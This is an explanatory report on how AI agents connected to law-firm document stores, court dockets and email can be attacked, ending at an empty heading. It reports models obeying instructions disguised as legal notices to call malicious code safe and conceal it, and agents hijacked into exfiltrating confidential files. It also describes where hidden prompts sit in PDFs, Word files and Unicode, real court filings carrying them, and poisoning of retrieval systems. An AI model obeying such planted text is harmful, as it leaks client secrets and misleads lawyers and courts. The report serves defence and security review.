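# Attack surfaces of AI agents connected to legal databases, document stores and communication tools

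## What do these agents connect to, and why does that expose them?

A legal AI agent is a language model connected to the systems lawyers use to store documents, research the law and write to clients. It receives a task in ordinary words, chooses and calls software tools, reads the results and decides on the next step. Unlike a chatbot that only answers, it can also search a file store, change a record or send an email. In 2026 the large AI suppliers began to offer law firms and company legal departments agents with ready-made connections to much of the software that lawyers use.

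The attack surface of a system is the set of points where an outsider can put something into it or get something out. In office software, familiar examples are a login page and an attachment that runs code. An agent's attack surface also includes the text it reads, because plain sentences in a document can change what it does next. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, a review of 116 papers, Chu (2026) argues that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also enlarges this surface.

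### One request, step by step

For example, a litigation associate might have an agent that can search the firm's matter files (a matter is one case or transaction the firm handles for a client), public court dockets, her email and the team's chat. She asks it to summarise a motion the opponent has just filed and to email the client a short note about it.

Software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model has to work from: the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the associate's request. The model reads this and writes a tool call, a structured request such as a docket search with the case number as its parameter. A separate program executes the call, using the associate's own credentials where the service requires a login, and adds the result, in this case the full text of the motion, to the context. The model then rereads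 the whole context, including the motion, and writes its next call. Later calls might search the matter files for the firm's earlier brief, then search her email for a question the client asked last week, and finally send the note. The process repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a call.

When the model decides what to look up and whom to email, its context contains both the associate's request and several pages written by the opposing side. The program that executes the model's calls can check whether the associate has permission to search that folder or send that message, but in the usual design it cannot trace a call to the sentence that prompted it.

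A connector is software that lets an agent read from or act in an outside service. Most of the new legal connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a server describes its tools to the agent and runs them. With MCP, firms do not need a separate integration for every pairing of AI product and document system, which is much of the reason connectors have multiplied so quickly.

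### The legal connectors of 2026

On 12 May 2026 Anthropic released more than 20 legal connectors for its assistant Claude, which it describes in *Claude per il settore legale* (2026). Its first legal plug-in had appeared only in February, according to the ABA Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude for Legal, expands generative AI offerings for lawyers*.

The list covers most of a firm's work. iManage and NetDocuments are document management systems, where firms file drafts, memos and correspondence by matter. Datasite runs deal rooms, secure online spaces where a seller shares its documents with possible buyers. Everlaw, Relativity and Consilio support e-discovery, the collection and exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. Trellis supplies dockets and filings from US state trial courts, and the non-profit Free Law Project supplies court opinions and federal dockets through its CourtListener database.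 Claude also works inside Outlook, where it sorts incoming matter work, drafts replies and schedules follow-ups.

Several of these connectors let Claude do more than read. It can create and update content in Box, a file store. It can also invite users into a deal room through Datasite and "govern access" through Relativity. An agent that can invite someone into a deal room can release documents in a way that a filter on outgoing email would not catch. Anthropic also offers scheduled tasks and gives triage of new intake as one example. Intake is largely mail from people the firm does not know, and a scheduled task may run when no lawyer is watching.

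Other suppliers have built similar products. On 17 September, OpenAI introduced Astra for Law, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model for legal research, and gave access only to selected firms. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, counts 26 partner plugins for ChatGPT released with it. Ambrogi (2026), in *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal, Now Come the Litany of Vendor Integrations*, could not get the full list from OpenAI and compiled a partial one. Many of the plugins on it search for and retrieve information, but the Intapp Celeste plugin also creates and updates records. Google's product dates from 25 August, when the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026) announced that it was a launch partner. The product connects the Gemini assistant to Microsoft 365, Google Workspace, iManage, NetDocuments, RelativityOne and CourtListener, among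 others, according to Google Cloud's *Purpose-built to streamline legal work*.

In mid-June, Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, opened early access to a connector library that covers Gmail and Google Drive as well as iManage, NetDocuments, Datasite and Box (Legal Support Network, *Centralise context with Harvey's connector library*). Microsoft's Legal Agent connects to far less. It is an early-access tool inside Word that reviews contracts and drafts edits for the user to approve (ABA Journal, *Microsoft introduces new legal artificial intelligence tool*). Its daily input still includes changes that a counterparty wrote.

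One document store can also connect to many agents. In May, iManage (2026) announced a single MCP server for the legal AI products Harvey and Legora, as well as ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot and a firm's own agents. A second announcement, in October, covered the server's use inside Legora (iManage, 2026). Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw research service, is extending its own links with iManage, and *Making legal AI work with the systems firms already trust* (Ashraf, 2026) names MCP as one area for the next round of that work. A firm may therefore have three or four agents reading the same matter files, each with a different set of other tools.

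The suppliers give nearly identical assurances about security. iManage says that access through its server is limited by permissions and fully logged. Google Cloud promises that the AI retrieves only what the attorney is already allowed to see. *NetDocuments Collaborates With Anthropic On Legal Industry MCP* (Bashorun, 2026) says that every call to NetDocuments runs on the user's own credentials and that ethical walls apply automatically. An ethical wall keeps named people in a firm away from a matter's information, usually because of a conflict of interest.

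These are vendors' accounts of their own products, but the design is sensible. If it works as they describe, the agent cannot open a file for the associate that she could not open herself. But her own access is often far wider than one task requires, and the principle of least privilege would give a program only the access its current task needs. Permissions in one system also don't apply outside it. Bashorun writes that documents never leave the platform, and also that Claude can reason across the repository, the web and email in a single request. Both can be true if the stored file stays on the platform. But a model must receive a passage to summarise it, so the text enters the model's context, and the next tool call can copy it into an email. Riley reports that the firm Latham & Watkins is working with OpenAI on governance design for permissions, ethical walls and client instructions,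 so at least part of that design was still in progress in September.

### Why a document can act as an instruction

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the associate's request and the opponent's motion all arrive in that sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train their models to give some parts more weight than others. This training makes the weighting likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a sentence in the motion can still affect the output just as one in the request can.

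Databases had a related weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the surname as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. It treats filters that detect attacks, training that ranks instructions above data, and markings that tell the model which text is data as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that, inside the model, "there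 is only ever 'next token'".

Measurements support the structural argument. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a formal measure of this separation and a dataset for estimating it from a model's outputs. No model tested achieved high separation. Careful prompting and further training either failed to improve it by much or made the models less useful. Those models are now more than two years old, so the result is poor evidence of how often a current model fails to separate the two. The structural argument is less dated, and suppliers acknowledge that some risk remains. Anthropic's guidance for Cowork, quoted in 2026 by LLRX, an online journal for lawyers, puts the chances of an attack at "still non-zero" after its safety measures.

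The NCSC concludes that designers should reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool.

### Injection, the confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is the general name for attacks that exploit this weakness. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, as when a visitor tries to talk a firm's public chatbot out of its rules. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user tries to change what the agent does by placing instructions in material it will read. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", reserves it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text and calls tricking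 a model directly "jailbreaking". He separates the two because developers who confuse them tend to dismiss the whole subject as a matter of embarrassing chatbot answers.

Indirect injection is the serious kind for the associate, because she has no wish to attack her own agent but her opponent might. LLRX gives the example of a document that tells an agent to search the mailbox for correspondence about a named person, attach the results to a report, send the report to an outside address and delete the working files. Writing such a passage takes no technical skill, and the writer can hide it or leave it in plain view. An agent that follows injected instructions is called a hijacked agent. Security researchers call the attack zero-click if it needs no click or approval from the victim beyond normal use of the assistant, such as the associate's request for a summary.

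The opponent in this case has no login to the firm's document system but does not need one, because the agent has the associate's. When the agent requests the strategy memo, the system receives a valid request from an authorised user and returns the memo. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. The usual fix is to make the program check who it is acting for. A language model cannot do this reliably because it has only the text to go by, so the NCSC describes it as an "inherently confusable deputy". Reviewing each action separately does not help much either. Chu observes that harm in agents arises from the combination of authorised actions, and in this example the associate reads memos and sends emails every day.

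Willison describes three conditions that together expose an agent to exfiltration, the sending of private information to someone who should not have it. The agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content (text or images that someone outside the organisation could have written or altered), and it has an outlet, meaning any channel through which it can send information outside. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". He lists products in which people had demonstrated such attacks by mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. The suppliers fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the outlet, which left the model as easy to confuse as before.

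That repair works when one company controls the whole product. It is much harder when a firm assembles its own tools, as MCP encourages, because the private data, the hostile text and the outlet may each come from a different supplier, with none of them at fault. A single connector can sometimes supply all three. Willison's example is the connector for GitHub, a site where programmers keep code. It could read public comments that anyone might post, reach private code, and publish changes that outsiders could see. Email also combines all three, and nearly every lawyer's agent will have email. Even without an outlet for stolen data, an agent can still give the associate a false summary or damage a file.

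### Who can write to the agent

An attacker needs a place to put text, and legal work is unusual in how many places it gives to people with opposed interests.

The opposing party in a lawsuit writes filings, letters to counsel and the documents it hands over in discovery, and the associate's team has a professional duty to read them. Lawyers have good reason to keep instructions aimed at an AI agent out of a signed filing, because the filing is a permanent record and the trick could end a career. Documents produced in discovery are a weaker point, because a client's employee or a third party may have written them years earlier, and there may be thousands. The Free Law Project itself encourages lawyers to have agents read incoming filings. Dahlberg (2026), in *Grounded Legal Research in ChatGPT*, suggests that an attorney use the CourtListener plugin to check every citation in an incoming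 brief, which requires the agent to read the brief.

A counterparty in a transaction writes contract drafts, margin comments and questions in the deal room. Its interests are narrower, but knowing the other side's lowest acceptable price or fallback wording for an indemnity is worth money to it within days.

A stranger needs only an email address to attack an agent. As Willison puts it, an attacker can email the model and tell it what to do. Strangers can also fill in a firm's intake form, and some can file papers in a public court. They know less about the matter than an opposing party does, but they have less to lose and can send the same message to many firms.

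An insider, such as an employee or a contractor with an account, can write to matter files, precedents and team chat. Someone blocked from certain files by an ethical wall has a particular reason to misuse this access, because a colleague's agent may be able to read those files and may also read a shared document that the blocked person can edit.

A connector's supplier writes the tool descriptions that enter the agent's context before work begins, as well as the results of every call. A criminal who has broken into the supplier's systems can write them too. Chu warns that an agent cannot distinguish a malicious MCP server from a legitimate one. The supplier may not be a well-known company. Anthropic lets any partner submit connectors to its directory, and one of its legal plugins installs community-built skills (reusable instructions for the model) from public registries after a security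 review.

### Counting the associate's attack paths

Suppose the associate's connectors can both search and write, so that her agent can post in chat and create sharing links to files as well as send email. An attack path consists of one source through which the instruction arrives, one private store from which the agent takes information, and one outlet through which the information leaves.

| Part of the set-up | Can outsiders write to it? | Is it a private store? | Outlet |
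|---|---|---|---|
| Matter files | Yes: discovery documents, counterparty drafts | Yes | Sharing link to a file |
| Court dockets | Yes: filings | No | Search terms sent to the docket service |
| Email | Yes: any incoming message | Yes | Outgoing message |
| Team chat | Yes: outside guests, text that colleagues paste in | Yes | Post in a channel with outside guests |
| Answer on her screen | No | No | Web address that loads as an image or opens as a link |
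| **Total** | **4** | **3** | **5** |

Any of the four sources can combine with any of the three stores and any of the five outlets, so there are 60 paths. In one, an instruction in the motion leads the agent to take the strategy memo from the matter files and send it out by email. In another, the mailbox is the source, the store and the outlet.

Sixty is an upper bound on the combinations to check, and many will turn out to be useless to an attacker. Search terms sent to the docket service, for example, reach only its operator, which doesn't help the opposing party unless that party can see the operator's records. The count also doesn't give the probability of a successful attack, which depends on how many hostile documents arrive and on the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. That rate depends in turn on whether the attempts are adaptive attacks,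 designed against the particular defence in use. In an illustration from LLRX, each attempt has a 0.01 percent chance of success and all attempts are independent, so 10,000 attempts give about a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again.

The count is most useful for judging a change. Suppose the firm connects a client portal, where clients upload documents and read the firm's replies. The portal is a source, a private store and an outlet at once, so the total doubles from 60 paths to 5 × 4 × 6 = 120. An internal archive that outsiders cannot write to and that cannot send data out would have raised it only to 4 × 4 × 5 = 80. Closing outlets reduces the count. Leaving only email cuts the original 60 paths to 12, and removing every outlet cuts them to zero, which is Willison's rule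 expressed as multiplication. The associate cannot remove every outlet, because she asked the agent to email her client.

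## How do hostile instructions arrive in documents and messages?

Many organisations can protect an AI agent partly by keeping strangers' material away from it, but a litigation team cannot, because an opponent's motion starts a deadline whether or not the team trusts its author. In August 2026 Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. of the Connecticut Superior Court warned that hostile instructions could arrive in an opponent's production, a witness statement or an expert report, and then extended the warning to "any incoming document" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*).

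One less obvious route is a patent applicant's file. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, point out that US patent law lets a third party add earlier publications directly to that file before the patent is granted. A competitor who wants the patent to be narrow has a motive to include instructions aimed at the applicant's AI tools.

### The page and the file

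A person sees a document as a picture, but a language model usually receives characters that a program called a parser has copied from the file. A PDF consists largely of commands that draw letters at a given position, size and colour. A simple parser keeps the letters and drops the size and colour, so a paragraph in tiny white type looks like blank space to a lawyer but enters the model's context as ordinary text. Before any American court had reported such a case, Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel asked in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether court systems sometimes take in one document while the judge reads another.

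Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of a page into text. It works from the same picture a person sees, so it cannot find pure white letters on a pure white page, though it can read grey letters too faint for most people to notice. Bush and Gray, like Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), describe OCR as another way for white text to reach a model, which is only partly right. Many scanned PDFs also contain a text layer, an invisible transcript behind the picture that makes the scan searchable. Whoever creates the file can put anything in that transcript.

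Word files and emails have more hiding places. A Word file stores comments and metadata (details such as its title and keywords) separately from the main text, and it can hold image descriptions for blind readers. Tracked deletions stay in the main text even when the reader has chosen a view that hides them. An email often contains formatted and plain-text versions of the same message, and the two need not match. The lawyer's mail program may show one while the connector passes the other to the agent. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also includes invisible characters. Some of them correspond to Latin letters, so an attacker can use them to write an invisible sentence that some models can decode.

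| Where the instruction sits | What a person sees | Does it reach the model? | Does comparing page and text expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White or tiny type | Blank space | Usually | Yes |
| Text layer behind a scan | The scan only | Usually | Yes, among many harmless differences |
| Comments, metadata, image descriptions | Nothing, unless the reader opens them | Depends on the connector | Only if the check covers those fields |
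| Invisible characters | Nothing | Often | Only if software checks the characters |
| Lettering inside an image | A picture, perhaps with faint words | If the system uses OCR or the model reads images | Often not |
| An ordinary sentence in the body | The sentence | Yes | No |

A firm can find out what its own connectors pass on by putting a different nonsense word in each of these places in a test file, fetching the file through the connector and checking which words appear in the returned text. The result may change when the supplier updates its parser.

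### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

The first known American case involved the simplest of these methods. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing a health-care company in Connecticut, and the court's chief clerk had denied his request for a default against it. On 24 July 2026 he filed a new motion for default with white text under the heading and again at the end. In the hidden text, he repeatedly instructed any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the filing and work towards undoing the clerk's denial. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reproduces Judge Spader's findings. News accounts give the type size as 3-point or 4-point, but the decision describes it only as "tiny-point type".

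A person, not software, found the hidden instruction. According to Harris Beach Murtha, the judge noticed odd white space in two of Elliott's filings while reading the docket on paper, but Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, credits someone working for the court. On 31 July Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid a line of nonsense in one filing, a greeting in another and a link to a cartoon clip in a third. At the hearing he said that the original instruction was an audit of the court's AI systems and that the later messages were a joke.

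Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review or decide filings, so there was no AI system to audit. Judge Spader denied the motion after reading a printed copy, according to a case summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary. Berman reports that Spader did use Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian ruling and Westlaw's AI features to check his authorities. Spader still sanctioned Elliott, writing that "the wrong lies in the attempt". He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a private approach to the judge that the other side can neither see nor answer. He also reasoned that the instruction was meant for the tools of any reader, including the defendant's lawyer.

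Opposing counsel might have run the motion through an AI tool and received a slanted summary. Elliott left out this possibility when he later told Koebler that there were only two possible outcomes: either the court used no AI and the text did nothing, or the court's AI read it and the audit succeeded. An audit also needs only a harmless marker word, but Elliott's text asked for a ruling in his favour.

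The judge withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, so he must now bring paper to the clerk's office. The law firm Alston & Bird thinks this prevents a repeat because prompt injection is inherently digital. Elliott disagrees, and The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ* reports his remark that pale grey text would survive printing and a later scan by the court. He is right on the technical point, since a scanner and OCR can pick up text that a reader misses.

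The Insider reports that Koebler's publication, 404 Media, gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them, and that they were a reason to doubt his good faith. This is weak evidence that the instruction would fail on a current model, because it was a single trial and a clerk and a judge had both found the motion deficient. ChatGPT's account of its own reasoning is even weaker evidence.

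### Parauapebas and the Galileu system

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, issued the ruling that Spader translated. A farm machinery operator was suing his employer for overtime and other pay. His initial petition contained white text on a white page telling an AI to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command it received. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* names the two lawyers whom the judge held responsible.

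This court analysed filings with Galileu, a generative AI system that Brazil's labour courts also use to draft decisions. Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspect passage, and a person then checked the file, according to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*. The court revealed the hidden words by changing the colour of the type. The judge fined the lawyers 10 percent of the amount in dispute, about R$84,250 or US$16,000, which was half the legal maximum. He found no concrete harm to the proceedings and did not punish the client, as Folhapress reported in *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026).

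Galileu's success is encouraging but limited evidence. A program can detect white type on a white background by checking the colour values in the file, without interpreting the text. The case shows that a court can run such a check before its AI processes a document, but it gives little indication of how Galileu would handle the same request in black type.

American summaries say the attack targeted the court's AI, but the lawyers deny this. In a joint statement quoted in O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, they said they were protecting their client "from AI itself" and that the command concerned the defence pleading, which lawyers, not judges, write. The command's wording fits their account, since contesting a petition and challenging its documents are the defendant's job. The judge considered both possible targets and condemned the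 conduct in either case. The bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days, and they said they would appeal. One of them separately said she had not had access to the case file before the judgment.

The lawyers' own account is more worrying for a law firm because it describes an attack on opposing counsel's drafting tool, which may have no equivalent of Galileu to screen its input. If the attack had worked, the employer's lawyers would have received a weak but fluent draft, with no sign that the other side had influenced it.

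### How often does this happen?

More Brazilian cases followed within months. In June an appellate judge in the state of Paraíba refused to suspend fines of R$32,800 on another lawyer, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). In July the state court of Acre adopted a security protocol against prompt injection and a technical note that treats hidden prompts as a new form of bad-faith litigation (Tribunal de Justiça do Acre, *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026*, 2026). A Supreme Court justice fined a lawyer R$5,000 for prompt injection, according to Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

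These cases show that lawyers and litigants try this, but not how often. Each became public because someone noticed it, and nobody knows how many other filings went unchecked. Ward (2026), in *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*, notes that the trick was used in job applications and academic manuscripts before it appeared in court filings. Alston & Bird writes that applicants "routinely" hide commands in résumés but gives no count, and a rate for résumés would not apply to signed court papers anyway. A firm could get a more relevant figure by scanning the last few years of its own incoming documents for concealed text.

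### Comparing the page with the text

That scan is also the simplest defence. To check a single motion, a lawyer can copy all the text into a plain text editor and look for anything that was not visible on the page. This worked on Elliott's filing. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* describes copying the heading and first paragraph into a word processor and deleting every word visible in the original, which left the hidden instruction.

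For a production of 10,000 documents, software has to check for hidden text. It renders each page as an image, runs OCR on it and compares the result with the parser's text. Anything that appears only in the parser's text is in the file but not visible on the page. Bush and Gray advise treating a difference as a reason to inspect the document, not as proof of an attack, because text layers and accessibility features also produce differences. In old scanned exhibits, the invisible text layer may differ from the page in hundreds of places because the first OCR program misread it. If 2% of the documents were flagged, someone would have to inspect 200.

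Pasting a document's text into a text editor does not reveal invisible characters, so a lawyer who checks it this way will see nothing wrong. Software can list or remove these characters, but this needs some care because some writing systems and emoji use a few of them legitimately.

A stricter alternative is to give the agent only the text that OCR recovers from the picture of the page. White type and false text layers then never reach the model, and nobody has to judge whether a difference is suspicious. However, the agent gets more misread words and damaged tables, and it loses any comments and tracked changes that don't appear in the picture. In a contract negotiation, those comments and changes may be what the lawyer most needs the agent to read.

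Both methods work only against hidden instructions. The cover letter to a discovery production could include a processing note in normal black type that asks reviewers to treat one category of documents as already cleared. The extracted text would match the page. A careful associate would find the request odd, but in a large production the agent may read the letter before any person does, or instead of one, so the letter's author would have no need to hide the note. Spader's reasoning also helps less here, because he treated the hiding as evidence of a malicious purpose and said that Elliott could have addressed AI tools in plain, visible words.

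### Instructions that look like legal text

In 2025 the security company Pangea tested whether AI models are more likely to obey an instruction when it looks like legal boilerplate. It called the technique LegalPwn. *Abusing Legal Disclaimers to Trigger Prompt Injections* describes how Pangea's researchers asked 12 models to review code containing a function that would give an outsider control of the computer. A comment in the code told the model not to mention that function and to call the code safe. Every model flagged the code as malicious when the instruction appeared as an ordinary comment. The researchers then put the same instruction inside a mock legal notice, such as a copyright warning, a confidentiality notice or a licence term, and several models obeyed it.

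A standing instruction from the developer to analyse code and warn of vulnerabilities helped some models and made others worse. Only one attack succeeded when a stronger version put safety above the user's wishes. The researchers then wrote a more elaborate injection, and at least one model, GPT-4o, followed it despite the stronger instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Phi 4 and Llama Guard 4 resisted in every test.

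The comparison between the bare comment and the disguised one is useful because only the framing changed. The other results need more caution. The models are now old and the task was code review, so the tests don't measure how a 2026 agent reads a contract. Pangea marked each attack as a success or a failure and did not report a rate over repeated trials. It also sells a filter that it says caught every attack.

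Later evidence on legal material is scattered. Techdirt mentions informal trials by lawyers in which only some models spotted hidden text in a document. In December 2025, researchers at PromptArmor got an instruction past the AI legal research assistant Vincent by presenting it as a witness quotation, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*.

Hostile instructions disguised as ordinary text are hard to spot in legal documents because legal writing is already full of instructions. Senders add confidentiality footers telling the recipient to delete the message, courts issue protective orders restricting who may see an exhibit, and contracts consist largely of statements about what someone shall do. The same sentence may be a routine term in one document and an attack in another, and a filter that removed every instruction would remove much of the documents' content.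 The agent has to report these sentences accurately to the lawyer without carrying them out.

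## Can a legal database or document store be poisoned?

When an associate asks an agent what cap on liability the firm usually accepts, a search program, rather than the associate, chooses what the agent reads. It picks a few passages from what may be millions. Anyone who can add text to that collection can try to plant a passage that the program will pick, which security researchers call poisoning. The planted text doesn't have to be hidden, and it often contains no instructions, because a false statement is enough to make the answer wrong if the model accepts it.

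### How a search chooses its passages

Many such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program fetches passages and the model writes its answer from them. Software first splits every document into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector, scores the stored passages against it and copies the few that score highest into the model's context.

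A common score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The software computes q · d by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the products. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

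Suppose vectors had only three numbers and the associate's question became (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. A genuine memo on liability caps also discusses insurance, and its vector is (4, 3, 5). It scores 24 / (5 × 7.07) = 0.68. An attacker's passage repeats the likely question, which supplies (3, 4, 0), and then gives a false answer, which adds 2 in the third place. The passage scores 25 / (5 × 5.39) = 0.93 and ranks above the memo. If the false answer added 5 instead of 2, the passage would score 0.71 and still rank above the memo.

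Real embedding models don't add text together exactly, but Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*. When they appended unrelated text to a question, the vector moved roughly at right angles to the question's own vector, so the similarity stayed high. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) points out that the attacker also has a simpler advantage, because the planted passage is tailored to one question and the genuine one is not.

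When software splits documents into passages, a passage from page 14 of an opponent's brief may not show who wrote it. Unless the software attaches that information, the model receives an advocate's account of a contract in the same form as the contract itself.

### From a planted passage to a wrong answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early demonstration, sets out the two conditions a poisoning attack must meet. The search must retrieve the planted passage, and the passage must then change the model's answer. With an agent, the passage can also meet the second condition by changing an action, such as sending an email to a different recipient.

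Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write short passages supporting a false answer and put the target question in front of each one. They planted five passages per question in a collection of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. A question-answering system that searched this collection and ran on Google's PaLM 2 model gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 test questions. The attacker needed no access to the model or to the existing texts. The attack succeeded 3 percent of the time when the planted passages contained only the question, and 69 percent when they supported the false answer but left out the question.

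The test favoured the attacker because the researchers had planted five passages per question and the system fetched five, so the model usually saw almost nothing but planted text. The questions also had short factual answers, and the models are now several generations old. Later attacks use less planted text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows the attacker one text per question and reports better results than earlier methods, and *ToxicRAG* (2026) works under the same limit.

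Some attacks fail when they have to get through a realistic search system. Earlier tests of injected product listings placed the hostile text directly in front of the model, according to *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That paper instead tested seven attacks on a full sequence of a search, a second model that reordered the ten best results, and a third step that wrote recommendations from the top five. When the altered listing had originally ranked tenth, the search dropped about a fifth of the attacks, because the added text made the listing a poorer match. A fixed command to ignore the task survived the search only 59 percent of the time. Attacks using strings of computer-optimised tokens succeeded less than 2 percent of the time overall. The attacks that stayed effective used text refined by another language model through trial and error. All the tests used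 one small model, chosen partly for its vulnerability, so the ranking of the attacks is more informative than the rates.

An attacker rarely knows the exact question, but a rough idea of it may be enough. In the medical tests by Xian and colleagues, planted texts still reached the top two results, usually about 80 percent of the time, after GPT-4 had reworded the questions. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, built planted documents from two randomly chosen terms of a long scientific query. These still reached the results in 39.5 percent of cases when the search combined keywords and meaning. Lawyers' questions are often easier to guess than such queries, since buyers' lawyers ask much the same things about change of control and pending litigation in every deal.

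*SilentRetrieval* (2026) found that its attack generally became less successful as the collection grew and more genuine passages competed to be retrieved. A folder for a single matter may therefore be easier to poison than a national case-law database. Human review of the documents is only a partial safeguard. Ten reviewers with language-research experience flagged 14.7 percent of *SilentRetrieval*'s planted documents as suspicious, compared with 56.7 percent of those made with the PoisonedRAG method.

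### How much of this applies to legal collections?

The most direct evidence on legal text comes from Xian and colleagues, who repeated their medical experiment on a set of Australian legal questions and answers. They report that planted documents again ranked high for the chosen questions. This establishes the first condition for legal text, but they did not test whether a model would then give wrong legal advice.

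*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) more closely resembles a law firm's software. It simulates a legal practice system in which the tester can alter or plant documents, as an insider or an intruder in iManage or NetDocuments could. Its test goals include getting the agent to put privileged material in a court filing or repeat incorrect legal advice. The tester starts with write access, so the tests don't measure how easily an outsider could get it.

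The claim that one planted precedent could change the advice of a real firm's agent is therefore inferred from results on encyclopedias, medical texts and product listings. The inference is reasonable, but the success rates may not carry over. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tried the same kind of attack on two collections. In one, a set of 67,941 posts about computer security, vector search alone retrieved both of the attacker's paired documents in 19 of 50 trials. Combining vector and keyword scores cut this to zero, but attacks optimised for both scores succeeded in 20 to 44 percent of trials.

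On a sample of Wikipedia articles, however, the search fetched the planted pair in all 25 trials, with or without keywords. Thornton counts these as failed attacks because the documents also turned up for harmless queries, which would make them easier to notice. That should not reassure a firm much, since the search still retrieved the planted documents every time. Thornton attributes the difference to specialised vocabulary, which hides planted text that would stand out in a general collection. Legal vocabulary is also specialised, so planted text may be hard to spot there, but the experiment did not include legal documents.

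Newer models are still vulnerable. Thornton gave the planted documents to five models and got the harmful answer in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 14 of 15 with Llama 4.

### Who can write to each store

The comparison below rests on how each kind of store normally takes in text, not on attack tests.

| Store | Who can add text | Main obstacle for a poisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial case-law database | The publisher's editors, and courts through their opinions | Needs a way into the publisher or its data feeds |
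| Public docket | Any party to a case | A signature and the risk of sanctions |
| Firm's precedent bank | Staff, and counterparties whose wording staff save | An approval step, if the firm has one |
| Shared deal room | The seller and its advisers, and bidders where the room takes questions | Upload records and liability for false statements |
| Mailbox | Anyone with the address | Spam filters |

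An edited database of opinions is the hardest of these to poison. But research services often offer briefs and other filings alongside the opinions, and an agent that searches everything will also fetch text written by the parties to a case. A docket has this weakness throughout, because the clerk checks whether a filing meets the formal requirements, not whether its account of the law is right. A filing can also carry hidden text into the docket.

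A deal room suits a dishonest seller because the collection is small, the seller writes most of it and the buyer's questions are predictable. Lies in deal rooms are an old problem, and the buyer has contractual remedies for them. But when the buyer uses an AI model to search the room, the seller can also write a document to rank first in the results, so that an unfavorable document never reaches the model.

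A counterparty can poison a firm's precedent bank even if only the firm's own people can save to it. Zou and colleagues name insiders as one way into a private company database, but a counterparty doesn't need an insider's knowing help. Suppose it slips an unusual exception into a long indemnity clause, the deal closes, and a junior lawyer saves the signed agreement as a precedent. A year later, another lawyer's agent retrieves the clause for a different client as an example of the firm's usual wording.

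### Poison that stays

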